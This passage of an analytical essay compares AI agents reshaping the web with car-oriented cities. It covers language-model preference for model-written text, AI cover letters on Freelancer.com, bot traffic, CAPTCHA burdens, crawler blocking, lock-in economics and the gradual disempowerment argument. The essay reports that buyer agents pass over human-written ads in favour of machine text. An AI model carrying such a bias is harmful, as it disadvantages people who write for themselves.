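The comparison with people is needed because a model might write better advertisements. Laurito and colleagues treat the rate at which people chose the model's text as the most that real quality could explain, and count any excess in the models' rate as bias. For products, the gap is 53 points for GPT-4's text, which is hard to attribute to the small human panel. For films, it is 12 points in one case and slightly reversed in the other. The film result is also harder to interpret because the models wrote their summaries from only the title and year, so the two texts could differ in content.

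Some of the models making the choices tended to pick whichever text came first. Llama 3.1 did so in 73 percent of product trials. Showing each pair in both orders stops this from favouring either author, but it pulls the measured preference towards 50 percent. If a model picks the first text 80 percent of the time regardless of who wrote it, and picks the model-written one in 90 percent of the remaining cases, its measured preference for model-written text is only 58 percent. The true preferences may therefore be stronger than the table suggests.

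In October 2026, Żatuchin recomputed the results in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* from the raw counts of 21,828 valid choices, and every value matched. He then tested whether each model favoured its own writing beyond the general preference for model-written text, and found an extra share of 1.9 percentage points. He repeated the calculation for all 120 possible ways of matching models to authors. Of these, 17 gave a result at least as large, so chance could easily explain the extra share. An effect of five points would very probably have shown up in the data.

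Because the models share preferences, a text that one favours will probably do well with the others, which is convenient for sellers. But someone who writes without AI can't count on a different agent to rate the text more highly. Żatuchin cites research in which 79 to 84 percent of the rules for what web content AI search engines favour were the same for Gemini, GPT and Claude. Owners who write their pages to appear in AI answers, a practice called generative engine optimisation, can therefore largely write for all three at once. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how such engines describe brands, and he notes that the question bears on his business.

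He reused the original choices, which came from models released in 2024 or earlier. Newer models may have lost the preference or have a stronger one. Suppose they have kept it, and a woman writes her own advertisement for a second-hand bicycle. Human buyers would on the whole prefer her text to a chatbot's, but buyers' agents would pass it over. Laurito and colleagues call the price of avoiding this a "gate tax". With free chatbots she would pay little money, but she would have to let a machine write for her even if she is a good writer.

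### Falling behind by hand

Car-oriented building moved shops and jobs farther from people on foot, who could walk no farther than before. Something similar can happen online, even though distance doesn't matter there. A person can fill in as many forms in an evening as she did five years ago, but each one is worth less if agents send thousands.

Whether this harms her depends on what she is competing for. Suppose that sellers' prices for the same lamp are spread evenly between $100 and $200. The lowest of n offers costs, on average,

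100 + 100 / (n + 1)

dollars. Someone who checks five shops expects to pay about $117, while an agent that checks 1,000 finds the lamp for about $100. She pays $17 more than the agent's owner but no more than she would have paid without agents. She may even gain, since a shop that faces many such agents has to cut its prices, and they are lower for her too.

A job or a flat goes to one applicant, so every additional application lowers everyone else's chances. LinkedIn reported 45 percent more job applications in 2025 than a year earlier, and many people think generative AI was a main cause. If the number of jobs had stayed the same, an average application's chance of success would have fallen by 31 percent, and applicants would have had to send 45 percent more applications to get the same number of offers. In financial markets, programs already trade faster than any person can.

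In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where people bid for short remote jobs and write a cover letter with each bid. The average job in their data drew about 51 bids. In April 2023 the site gave workers on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a letter to fit the job. Workers used it for about 17 percent of all later bids, and employers couldn't see which ones.

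Cui and colleagues scored how closely each letter's wording matched the job description. Before the tool was introduced, a letter one standard deviation closer to the description had about a 17 percent better chance of winning the job, presumably because a tailored letter showed effort and interest. Afterwards, the link between tailoring and being contacted by the employer fell by 52 percent. It also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers had stopped trusting careful letters, so a worker who still spent half an hour on one could no longer show that effort. GPT-4 came out a month before the tool and may have caused part of the fall.

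Employers relied more on reputation scores from past work, which newcomers lack. The link between these scores and being contacted grew by 22 percent. The number of people hired and their wages did not measurably change, so any harm came from changes in who got the work.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same site to simulate a market in which written applications revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often than before AI, and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Applications in the real market had not become this uninformative.

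The tool also helped people, and workers whose letters had been the most generic improved the most. This may have given good programmers who write poorly a better chance of being hired. Freelancer.com caps the number of bids each member can send in a month, so it did not face the flood of bids that an uncapped site might. Most workers sent the generated letter almost unchanged, but those who spent longer editing it received more offers, perhaps partly because people take more trouble over jobs that suit them.

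## How machine traffic crowds people out of shared space

Freelancer.com's monthly cap on bids keeps its job listings from being flooded, but it also limits members who write every letter themselves. This effect has gone much further on streets and websites, where it happens in two steps. First, machine traffic makes a shared space dangerous to use or expensive to run. Then somebody puts up a barrier or stays away, and people lose part of the space even though no rule excludes them.

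### Friends on three San Francisco streets

Around 1970, the urban designer Donald Appleyard and his colleague Mark Lintell interviewed residents of three San Francisco blocks that looked alike but had very different amounts of traffic. They asked residents how many friends and acquaintances they had on the street, and published the averages in 1972 in *The Environmental Quality of City Streets*.

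| Street | Vehicles per day | Friends per person | Acquaintances per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 2,000 | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| Moderate traffic | 8,700 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| Heavy traffic | 15,750 | 0.9 | 3.1 |

Appleyard and Lintell also asked people to mark their home territory on a map. Residents of the light street tended to draw the whole block, while some on the heavy street drew only their own building or flat. People mostly used the heavy street's sidewalk to get somewhere else.

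The study included only about a dozen interviews per street. The light street also had more families with children, who tend to know their neighbours, and its residents had lived there about twice as long. Some of the difference may therefore come from who chose to live where, though traffic influences that choice too. Joshua Hart repeated the study in Bristol in 2008 and found that residents had an average of 5.35 friends on a street with 140 vehicles a day and 1.15 on one with about 21,000. The second study makes chance an unlikely explanation, but its results may also partly reflect who chose to live where.

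### Children who stopped walking alone

In 1971, 80 percent of seven- and eight-year-olds in an English survey went to school without an adult. By 1990 only 9 percent did, according to Mayer Hillman, John Adams and John Whitelegg in *One False Move*. Parents who went along most often gave traffic as the reason. Those who drove their children to school also added to the traffic that worried other parents.

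Over the same years, motor traffic in Britain roughly doubled, yet the number of children killed on the roads fell by about half. The government presented the fall as a success for road safety. Hillman and his colleagues argued that the roads had not become safer and that parents had taken their children off them. Deaths can fall even as a street becomes more dangerous if fewer children use it.

The surveys covered a small number of schools in five areas, and other things had changed by 1990. More families owned a car, and some parents found it convenient to drop a child off on the way to work. Traffic also can't be the whole explanation. In 2010 researchers at the Policy Studies Institute, which had published the earlier work, asked parents of primary school pupils whether their children could come home from school alone. In England 25 percent said yes, compared with 76 percent in Germany,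 where car ownership was at least as high.

### American pedestrian deaths

Drivers in the United States killed 4,109 pedestrians in 2009 and about 7,150 in 2024, according to federal figures and an estimate by the Governors Highway Safety Association. Deaths rose 74 percent while the population grew about 11 percent, though deaths in 2024 were about 4 percent lower than in 2023.

Most of these deaths happen after dark, and many happen on wide, fast roads lined with shops and apartments. Researchers have blamed taller vehicles, phones and the movement of poorer households to suburbs built around such roads, but they haven't agreed on how much each contributes. Like the English count, this one leaves out how far people walked, so it can't be used to tell how dangerous walking a mile has become.

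### Railings, footbridges and missing crossings

Many British towns put steel railings along the kerb at busy junctions. They keep people from stepping into the road, but they force anyone going straight across to walk to the next gap. A person who crosses anyway can end up trapped on the traffic side. Transport for London compared 70 sites before and after removing their railings and found that collisions that killed or seriously injured a pedestrian fell by 56 percent. Engineers had picked places where they thought removal was safe, and there were only a few dozen such collisions, so this is better evidence that those railings were unnecessary than that railings cause collisions.

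A footbridge separates people from cars completely but makes the walk much longer. It must be about 5.5 metres above the road to clear trucks. A wheelchair ramp with the usual maximum slope of 1 in 12 then needs 66 metres on each side, so crossing a 20-metre road becomes a trip of about 150 metres. Even people who can manage stairs often avoid the bridge. In a 1965 British study, Moore and Older found that most people used a bridge or underpass when it was as quick as crossing the road, but almost everyone crossed through the traffic when it took 50% longer.

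Many American roads have no pedestrian crossing. Under the national manual that traffic engineers follow, a pedestrian signal has generally required about 100 people an hour crossing for at least four hours a day, or a record of crashes. A road that frightens people away will not reach that count, even if many of them would like to cross.

In 2010 Raquel Nelson got off a bus in Marietta, Georgia, across a wide road from her apartment. The nearest crosswalk was about 0.3 miles away, a 12-minute detour with small children. She crossed at the stop, and a driver killed her four-year-old son. A jury convicted her of vehicular homicide, although she had been on foot. Prosecutors eventually dropped that charge, and she paid a fine for jaywalking.

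### What 57 percent means

On 3 June 2026 Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, announced that bots had overtaken people in web traffic for the first time. Bots are programs that request web pages automatically. They include AI agents, but also search engine crawlers, programs that check whether a site is working, and programs that steal passwords. Cloudflare's tracker put the bots' share at 57.4 percent, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026). The share varies, and Thubron (2026), in *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet*, saw 56 percent on the tracker that week, with peaks of 62 percent.

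The 57 percent is a share of requests for HTML, the code of the page itself, on sites that use Cloudflare. A person's browser fetches the HTML and then the page's images, scripts and fonts, while a bot that needs only the text can stop after the HTML. When Cloudflare counts requests of every kind, traffic is still about two thirds human, as flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* points out. The two figures are consistent if a human visit to a page produces, on average, about 2.7 times as many requests as a bot's. The HTML count is probably the better guide to page visits, so the accusation of lying goes too far, but Prince did present the 57 percent figure as a fact about the whole internet.

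Neither count measures people or the time they spend. Thubron notes that humans still do most of the watching, scrolling, posting and shopping. Prince often says that a person shopping for a camera might visit five websites and an agent 5,000. If one of 1,000 shoppers used such an agent, it would make 5,000 visits and the other 999 shoppers would make 4,995. Bots would account for about half the traffic, although 99.9 percent of the shoppers were still visiting the sites themselves.

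AI agents account for only part of the 57.4 percent, although SiliconANGLE credits them with all of it. Flyingpenguin reports that agents acting for users are the smallest of Cloudflare's bot categories, behind search crawlers and the programs that collect text to train AI models. Non-AI bots were already making more HTML requests than people at the start of 2025, and AI bots averaged 4.2 percent of such requests that year, according to VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data*. In IBM's *The web's top user?* (2026), Rynne Whitnah of IBM calls the June figure "a bit of a shift, but not a seismic one".

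Other companies date the change differently. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, reports that the French technology group Thales puts it in 2023, and that nobody can see traffic across the entire web. She also cites the security firm HUMAN Security, which found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851 percent in a year, a rate only possible from a very small start. Training crawlers still made up 67.5 percent of AI traffic in the same data. Bots are therefore a large and growing part of the load on websites, but most of that load does not yet come from agents carrying out tasks.

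### What the load costs

Drivers on a crowded road feel the delay themselves, but on the web, whoever pays for the servers usually notices heavy bot traffic first. Readers find out only when pages slow down or stop loading.

Bots cost the Wikimedia Foundation more than readers do because more of their requests reach its two main data centres. The foundation keeps copies of popular pages in caching centres around the world, which handle most human requests. People tend to want the same pages at the same time, as they did when the Catholic Church announced Pope Leo XIV in May 2025. Crawlers request every page, including those nobody has opened in months, which the main data centres have to supply, according to the foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* (2025).

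In April 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that bots accounted for about 35 percent of page views but at least 65 percent of its most expensive traffic (quoted in jsr6720, *Robots all the way down*). So a bot's page view was about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be an expensive one. *The Signpost* (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors, reported that the bandwidth Wikimedia uses for images and video had grown by 50 percent since January 2024, mostly because programs were copying its free pictures for AI models. That leaves less spare capacity for surges of readers, such as during a papal election, and engineers spend their time blocking crawlers.

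Libraries and museums have far smaller budgets. Weinberg (2025), in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, surveyed institutions that put their collections online. Of the 43 that responded, 39 had seen a recent rise in traffic, and 27 of those attributed it to bots gathering AI training data. The bots tend to arrive in bursts, and most institutions did not recognise them until their websites were already struggling. In a 2025 survey by the Confederation of Open Access Repositories, whose members keep universities' research papers online, more than 90 percent of the 66 respondents had encountered aggressive bots, usually more than once a week.

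Institutions with a problem are more likely to answer such a survey, and many could not be certain which visitors were bots, because their visitor-counting software was not designed to identify them. The shares are therefore probably too high for collections in general. But the outages did happen, and nobody could use a collection while it was offline.

### Proving that you are human

Websites have responded to machine traffic with tests, login pages and outright blocks. The best-known test is the CAPTCHA, a small task meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as typing distorted letters or picking out photographs with traffic lights. Mozilla wrote in June 2026 that people were meeting more CAPTCHAs, login demands and block pages than ever before. In *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era*, Mozilla calls the sites' response understandable but thinks it also drives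 away visitors the sites want.

In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues had 1,400 people solve a total of 14,000 CAPTCHAs of ten types. The average time ranged from 3.6 seconds for the easiest type to 42.7 for the hardest. The average also rose by 0.09 seconds for each year of age, so a 70-year-old would need nearly four seconds longer than a 30-year-old. In a second experiment, between 18 and 45 percent of participants gave up a small paid job after seeing the first CAPTCHA. The share who would abandon a purchase or a benefit claim could be quite different.

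The few seconds each CAPTCHA takes add up across the web. For *Dazed & Confused*, Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) added Google's reCAPTCHA v2, the most common kind, to a real page where students at a Californian university opened accounts and recovered passwords. They timed more than 3,600 users over 13 months. They estimate that people worldwide have spent 819 million hours on 512 billion of these tests, or 5.8 seconds each. The number of tests is the weak part of the estimate. It matches a 2010 figure of 100 million daily users held constant for 14 years, though version 2 only came out in 2014 and the number of daily users has probably grown since 2010. The total could easily be much too high or too low, but it would still be at least hundreds of millions of hours.

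People might accept that burden if the tests worked. But Searles, Prapty and Tsudik cite attacks in which programs solved 85 percent of reCAPTCHA's image challenges, and they conclude that reCAPTCHA provides no security. That is a little too strong, since even a weak test costs a bot's owner something and keeps out the simplest bots.

For blind people the usual alternative is an audio CAPTCHA, a recording of letters and numbers over background noise. Earlier studies gathered by Fanelle, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Blind and Human*, found that people solved visual CAPTCHAs in 9.8 seconds with 93 percent success, and audio ones in 51 seconds with 50 percent success. Someone who keeps trying until she passes would then need about

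9.8 / 0.93 = 10.5 seconds

for the visual test and

51 / 0.50 = 102 seconds

for the audio one, if each attempt takes equally long. A success rate of 50 percent is also well below the 85 percent that programs reached on images. The two tests differ, so this is a loose comparison, but a test that machines pass more often than the people it admits is sorting visitors the wrong way round.

Part of the trouble with audio CAPTCHAs is that as a blind person types an answer, her screen reader speaks each letter aloud over the recording. Fanelle and colleagues designed four audio tests, including one that asks how many of a series of sounds came from birds, and tried them with 67 blind and visually impaired people. Participants were faster and more accurate on all four than on the standard test, though the easiest ones were also easier for a program to guess. People who can neither see nor hear well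 can't use either the visual or the audio version. They made up 81 of the 1,539 screen reader users in *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results* (2024) by WebAIM, an American accessibility organisation. Respondents ranked CAPTCHAs as the worst problem on the web by a notable margin, and that ranking had hardly changed in 14 years.

WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026) has no such ranking, but 22.9 percent of respondents thought the web had become less accessible over the past year, up from 18.6 percent in the previous survey, while 32.2 percent thought it had become more accessible. Respondents to both surveys were volunteers, and the question doesn't separate bot defences from other causes.

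Tor Browser protects its users' privacy by sending their traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers, so a website sees only the last computer and not where the user is. Hundreds of strangers may be using that computer at once, and if one of them attacks a site, the site's defences may block them all. In *ReporTor* (Micallef, Cartier and colleagues, 2026), five experts on the research team used Tor Browser for their own browsing for a month and filed 119 reports of problems. In 61 percent of the reports a page was inaccessible, and 18 percent mentioned CAPTCHAs, some of which never ended. The five experts do not represent Tor's users as a whole, and they often reported a recurring problem only once. They could reproduce about half of the problems exactly.

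Bot defences also hinder researchers who check on websites. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited the 10,000 most popular sites with the automated browsers that researchers use to study privacy and security. Between 7 and 15 percent of the sites blocked them, depending on the browser's settings. These visitors were automated, although Osmonbekov presents the result as detection systems misfiring on real traffic. The blocking harms people indirectly, because a site that blocks such a browser also drops out of studies that would tell its users how it tracks them. Of the 81 papers that the three researchers reviewed, 83 percent did not mention the problem.

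Railings hold people back so that cars can keep moving, whereas CAPTCHAs are meant to stop machines and block people by mistake. That should make the web's barriers easier to improve, because site owners want human visitors to get through. But agents increasingly behave like people, so a test strict enough to stop them will also stop more people.

### The argument over closing the web

Site owners say they have to defend themselves against AI bots, and their critics largely agree. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an online civil liberties group, grants in a June 2026 article that AI bots can slow websites or take them offline, and that some sites can't afford to upgrade. The news site Techdirt says it doesn't mind AI programs reading its 80,000 articles as long as they don't crash its servers. Some of its readers thought this was too generous. One, who had spent decades studying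 online attacks, called the crawlers among the worst abuse he had seen and told the site not to blame the victims.

The critics object to barriers that do more than protect a server. EFF points out that journalists, security researchers, archives and price comparison services all collect web pages automatically. It is fighting proposals to make bots identify themselves cryptographically, which are before the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets technical standards for the internet. A site could then admit only the bots on an approved list and keep out a competitor, a dissident or anyone who hadn't paid. EFF supports separate work by the task force to stop bots from overloading sites.

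Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* reports that Reddit told the Internet Archive, which keeps historical copies of web pages, that it would start blocking the archive's crawler. Reddit's reason was that AI companies could get its posts from the archive without buying a licence, so server load was hardly a factor. Many sites also block Common Crawl, a non-profit that has supplied copies of the web to researchers for over a decade and also supplies AI companies. Blocking archives matters to ordinary readers because pages disappear. The Pew Research Center found that 38 percent of the pages that existed in 2013 were gone ten years later.

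Techdirt's editor uses an AI tool to check his drafts against their sources, but the tool will not open articles from The New York Times and NBC News. He argues that sites should treat copying everything for training differently from reading one page at a user's request. The distinction also matters for disabled people. In WebAIM's 2026 survey, 40.6 percent of screen reader users said they commonly use AI for guidance in performing an online task. Blocking AI tools may leave these users with a page they could not use on their own.

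The distinction holds for a single reader but weakens as numbers grow. Opening 5,000 pages puts the same load on a server whether a company is copying them or a shopper's agent is reading them, and a million such agents would take a small museum's website offline even if their users meant no harm. Site owners have the strongest case when a defence limits how much any visitor can take, and the weakest when it shuts out an archive to protect a licensing deal. Many real defences fall in between, such as services that let sites charge crawlers for access.

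Bots do harm by making so many requests, so Mozilla proposes that sites check whether a visitor stays within a reasonable limit, without identifying the visitor. With Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Shopify, Mozilla is developing Private Access Control Tokens, which should replace many CAPTCHAs and forced logins, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*. A service that already knows a person, such as the company that provides her private connection, would vouch for her to the site, and neither the service nor the site could track her. Mozilla admits that opening such a system to any site while keeping it private is a hard problem, and that work on it has only started. Even if the system succeeds, it will do little for the Internet Archive, whose crawler has to make far more requests than any limit meant for one reader would allow.

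## Lock-in: when an early choice becomes hard to reverse

A website owner can remove a CAPTCHA in an afternoon, and Transport for London took down the railings at 70 sites. But moving shops and jobs back within walking distance of people's homes would take decades, because families and firms have bought houses, cars and warehouses suited to the current distances. How stuck people could become with a web arranged for AI agents depends on what makes some early choices so much harder to undo than others.

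### How a small lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the best-known answer. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, considered a market in which two technologies, A and B, do the same job. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and each chooses A or B for good. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology also improves as more people adopt it, because its makers learn from experience. So for each person

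payoff = private preference + gain per adopter × number of earlier adopters

Suppose that someone prefers B by 10 units and that each earlier adopter adds 2. She will choose A if

2 × (adopters of A − adopters of B) > 10

which happens once A leads by more than 5. People who prefer A by 10 units switch to B once B leads by more than 5. Until then everyone follows their own taste, so the lead goes up or down by one at random, like a running count of coin tosses. It reaches six in one direction or the other after 36 people, on average. From then on everyone chooses the leader, and each new adopter makes it harder to abandon. The winner need not be the better technology, and nobody could have predicted it from people's preferences.

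Anyone who wants to keep the losing technology going has to act early. A subsidy of just over 2 units brings back the people who prefer B when A leads by 6, but it takes just over 190 when A leads by 100. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, applied this to road and rail freight, assuming that both get cheaper per ton as they carry more. A government then has trouble balancing the two, because a small subsidy does not revive the mode that has fallen behind and a large subsidy can drive out the other.

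He suspected that chance had also played a part in the choice of engine for cars. Gasoline gained its decisive edge over steam between 1896 and 1898, when one or two gasoline models were briefly better than the steam cars on sale. A 1970 NASA study concluded that a steam car could be designed to weigh about the same as an ordinary car and cost no more to fuel. But early steam cars took a long time to start, so gasoline probably did not win by luck alone.

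Each new driver made driving more attractive relative to walking or taking the bus, in large part by making those alternatives worse. New drivers brought more garages and better roads, but they also made walking more dangerous and left buses with fewer passengers. Arthur noted that switching points still appear when adopters of one technology affect the payoff of the other. The result for people can be very different, though. Suppose a woman values walking at 30 and driving at 20, and each new driver lowers the value of walking by 2 without affecting other drivers. After six new drivers, walking is worth 18 to her, so she freely chooses to buy a car and ends up 10 units worse off than she was at the start.

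### Durable or inefficient

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, accept that early choices last but doubt that the lasting ones are often mistakes. They criticize Arthur's example of a market that settles on the worse of two technologies. The first adopter gets 10 from A and 4 from B. Every ten people who adopt A raise its payoff by 1, and every ten who adopt B raise its payoff by 3. Each person in turn picks A, although with 100 adopters B would give each of them 34 and A would give 20.

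Liebowitz and Margolis reply that people who expected 100 adopters would pick B from the start. If a company owned B, it could also pay the first users to choose it and charge later ones more. The market goes wrong only if nobody who knows that B would be better can profit from knowing it. They point to home video, where Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for two years. VHS recorders with four hours of recording time arrived in 1977 and were outselling Betamax within months.

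They also count the cost of switching. If a better street plan would gain a town $50 million but cost $80 million to build, the town is right to keep the old one, however much its residents regret the original choice.

Economists use "path dependence" for outcomes that depend on earlier ones, and Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of it. In first-degree path dependence, leaving the early choice would be costly, but nobody loses by staying with it. In second-degree path dependence, people later learn that another choice would have been better, but they could not have known at the time. In third-degree path dependence, people fail to make a better choice that was, or still is, known and feasible. Liebowitz and Margolis call this loss remediable and regard only this kind as a failure.

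Cars offer examples of all three. Driving on the right is a first-degree case, because a country would have to alter its junctions and signs to switch sides, and the left would be no better. The effect of exhaust on the climate is a second-degree case, at least for choices made in the 1920s, when hardly anyone knew about it. The route of Interstate 95 through Overtown in Miami looks third-degree, because officials had a less destructive route available and rejected it. So do many parking minimums, which cost more than they are worth and which a council can vote to repeal.

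The economic historian Puffert objects in *Path Dependence* that the three degrees leave out who wins and who loses. He had competing firms in mind, but the point applies at least as well to streets. If drivers gained $2 for every $1 that walkers lost, a city's choice of cars could count as efficient even though some walkers could no longer reach a shop. He also notes that most supporters of the theory were thinking of cases where people could not foresee the payoffs, so showing that such a mistake was not remediable does little to refute them.

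The reply to Arthur works best in markets. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, acknowledge that nobody can get rich by selling better laws the way a company can by selling a better video recorder, and they are less confident that people escape bad choices where law develops out of earlier law. This matters for the car because governments built the Interstates and wrote the zoning codes, but most websites and AI agents belong to private firms that can profit from winning back dissatisfied customers.

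### Cities that outlast their reasons

Los Angeles had one of the world's largest streetcar networks in the 1910s and ran its last streetcar in 1963. *Vestiges of Transit* (Brooks and Lutz, 2019) found that where people live still reflects the old lines, and that this influence has not faded since the streetcars stopped. According to their article *Long Dead Streetcars Still Shape L.A. Neighborhoods*, in Zócalo Public Square, places less than half a kilometre from a former line have more than twice the population density of places two kilometres away. In 1940, areas 0.3 kilometres from a line had about 3,000 more people per square kilometre than areas 2.7 kilometres away, and the difference was the same in 2010.

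Brooks and Lutz tested several explanations and found that zoning accounts for nearly all of the pattern. The city's first zoning code, in 1922, allowed more construction near the streetcar lines, where people had already built more. About 30 percent of properties have changed designation since then, but the changes were unrelated to distance from the lines. Features of the locations, which may have attracted the streetcar companies, account for only about a third of the pattern. Newer buildings near the lines are just as dense, so old apartment blocks do not explain it either.

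This does not prove that the zoning caused the density, because residents and shopkeepers who had gathered near the lines may have kept the rules that suited them. Brooks and Lutz conclude that regulation and clustering reinforce each other. In this case lock-in helped people on foot. Land near the old lines is still more likely to hold shops and other businesses, which people can walk to in a city famous for driving.

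Some cities have long outlasted their original purpose. Boats on American rivers once had to stop at falls and rapids, where people carried the cargo around by land, a practice called portage. Traders gathered at these places, and Richmond, Virginia, grew up at the falls of the James River. Canals and railways made portage unnecessary in the nineteenth century. Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, found a town or city today at nearly every place where a river in the southeastern United States crosses the fall line, the last set of rapids before the coast. These places have not shrunk relative to others.

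Bleakley and Lin looked for something old and valuable, such as housing or railways, that might still hold people in portage cities, and found nothing that explained why people stayed. Portage cities even have a smaller share of very old housing than the other places in the study. Their explanation is that people and firms want to be near one another and care less about where, so they go where a city already exists.

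Research on Japan seems to support the opposite conclusion. Bombing destroyed much of the country's cities in the Second World War, but they soon returned to their earlier growth trends. This suggests a city's location determines its size, whatever happens to it. Bleakley and Lin think good sites may be scarcer in Japan than along American rivers. Both findings, however, imply that buildings don't keep a city where it is.

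### What lasts and for how long

A car-oriented city has several layers, which people replace at different speeds. The lifetimes below are rough, and those for AI agents are partly guesses because few people used agents before 2025.

| Layer | Car-oriented city | Lifetime | AI agents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Streets, highways, property lines | A century or more | Protocols such as MCP | Decades, if most firms adopt one |
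| Structures | Houses, shops, garages | 50 to 100 years | Websites and apps | 3 to 10 years |
| Law | Zoning, parking, rules for walkers | Until repeal, often 50 years or more | Few rules so far | Unknown |
| Industry | Carmakers, road builders, suburban shops | Decades | Firms that have replaced staff with agents | Until they can hire and train again |
| Skills and habits | Walking to school, taking the bus | About a generation | Doing or checking a task by hand | A few years to a generation |

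The layout lasts longest because nobody can change it alone. Fifth Avenue's sidewalks were still narrow a century after the city cut them. An owner can replace a building without the neighbors' agreement, but the new one has to fit the same street and obey the same code. A council can repeal a law in an evening, but seven in ten properties in Los Angeles kept their 1922 zoning designation into the 2010s. Habits can change within a generation, as when English parents stopped letting children walk to school alone.

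Industries can take decades to rebuild. Los Angeles had no urban rail line for 27 years after its last streetcar stopped running. The line that opened in 1990 ran to Long Beach along nearly the same route as an old streetcar line.

Each layer also makes the others harder to change. Puffert's example is the gauge, or width, of railway track. George Stephenson, who built some of the first modern railways, used the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches that he knew from coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have mostly preferred a wider gauge, but more than half of the world's railways use Stephenson's. New wheels have to fit the existing track and new track has to fit the existing wheels, so railways have replaced every part many times without changing the gauge.

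### Software is easier to rebuild

Most of a website is easier to change than a railway gauge. Companies rewrite their sites every few years, and each rewrite is a chance to restore something that people have lost. Individual users are also freer than the adopters in Arthur's model, who choose once and permanently. Someone who has an agent book one flight can fill in the form herself for the next, as long as the form still exists. By contrast, a car owner has spent thousands of dollars before the first trip, which makes each further trip by car look cheap.

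AI also lowers the cost of bringing back a human interface, because the coding agents that can add machine interfaces to websites can also write a form for people. Suppose a hotel takes bookings only from agents, and each year 2,000 people who would rather book for themselves go elsewhere, costing the hotel $5 each. A booking page that costs $21,000 would pay for itself in just over two years. If a coding agent cuts the cost to $2,100, it would take about eleven weeks.

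Someone other than the hotel could even build the page. If the hotel offers agents a booking tool, a programmer can write a screen with a date box and a button that calls the same tool. This is much easier than turning a highway into a sidewalk. But the hotel would have to give the program access, and it might refuse.

Software firms have also lost leads that looked secure. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* cites Facebook's win over Myspace, and Google's over Yahoo and AltaVista, as cases in which a company got ahead and could then lock in the market. But Myspace and AltaVista had led before Facebook and Google overtook them. Google has since led web search for more than twenty years, so a software market can be open at first and hard to enter later.

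### What AI cannot rebuild as quickly

Protocols are the web's closest equivalent to the railway gauge. An agent that supports MCP is useful because many services run MCP servers, and services run them because many agents can use them. Each firm can rewrite its own code at any time but must keep to the shared format. Adding a missing feature to that format is harder once thousands of firms depend on it. A later version of MCP could require proof that a person had consented to an action, for example, but old and new software would have to work together while everyone upgraded. Lock-in also protects people's access to the web, because billions of browsers read HTML and a site that dropped it would lose their users.

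Closed offices are harder to bring back than deleted web pages. To reopen a branch, a bank needs premises and staff with the kind of local knowledge that Nguyen thinks another bank cannot quickly learn. A bank could restore a deleted web form within days, but that would not help a customer who relied on the counter because she could not use the website.

People can lose skills even where the equipment survives. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that organisations which replace staff with AI build up "capability debt", because they save money now but lose the knowledge needed to maintain their systems. Cutting junior jobs has a delayed effect, since today's juniors would have become the experts of the 2040s. This is plausible, but if AI can maintain the systems, the lost skill matters mainly to people who want to check its work or do without it.

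Firms that depend on agents may find it hardest to go back. If an insurer cut its claims staff from 50 people to five because agents handled the rest, it could rebuild the claims screen in a day but would have almost nobody to use it. Its prices would also be based on the lower wage bill, so rehiring would put it at a disadvantage unless its competitors rehired too.

### Why governments and firms have needed people

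Residents who wanted to change car policy had some leverage because councillors needed their votes, employers needed staff who could get to work, and shops needed customers who could reach them. This leverage helped the Netherlands turn back towards the bicycle from the 1970s. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could weaken such leverage.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with two reasons why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People deliberately steer them by voting and by choosing what to buy, and economies and governments have been unable to run without people. Pay for labour has made up about 60 percent of American economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is now about 70 percent of output, so most of the economy consists of people making things for other people. Governments need workers to tax, officials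 to apply the law, and soldiers and police who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think this need for people may have done more than elections to make governments look after their citizens.

If AI can do the work, the need for people shrinks, and this can become hard to reverse without any plot or disobedient AI. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to firms that do not. Workers and employers stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which speeds up the change. Governments that collect most of their revenue from AI companies have less reason to care whether citizens are educated or content. Companies with growing profits can also spend them on lobbying for rules that favour further automation.

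Redistribution would not fully solve the problem, because citizens would depend on the government for their income while the government would need little from them. People might be richer than they are now and could still vote, but have little influence over what happens.

The nearest existing example is the rentier state, whose government lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens, and tends to be less answerable to them. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use and concludes that countries should pass one before their governments lose the incentive to do so. It also states that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have spent much of the oil money on jobs and subsidies for citizens. Rentier states are therefore evidence that citizens tend to have less political influence,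 but not that they become poor. Norway's citizens have kept their influence, probably because the country was a democracy long before it found oil.

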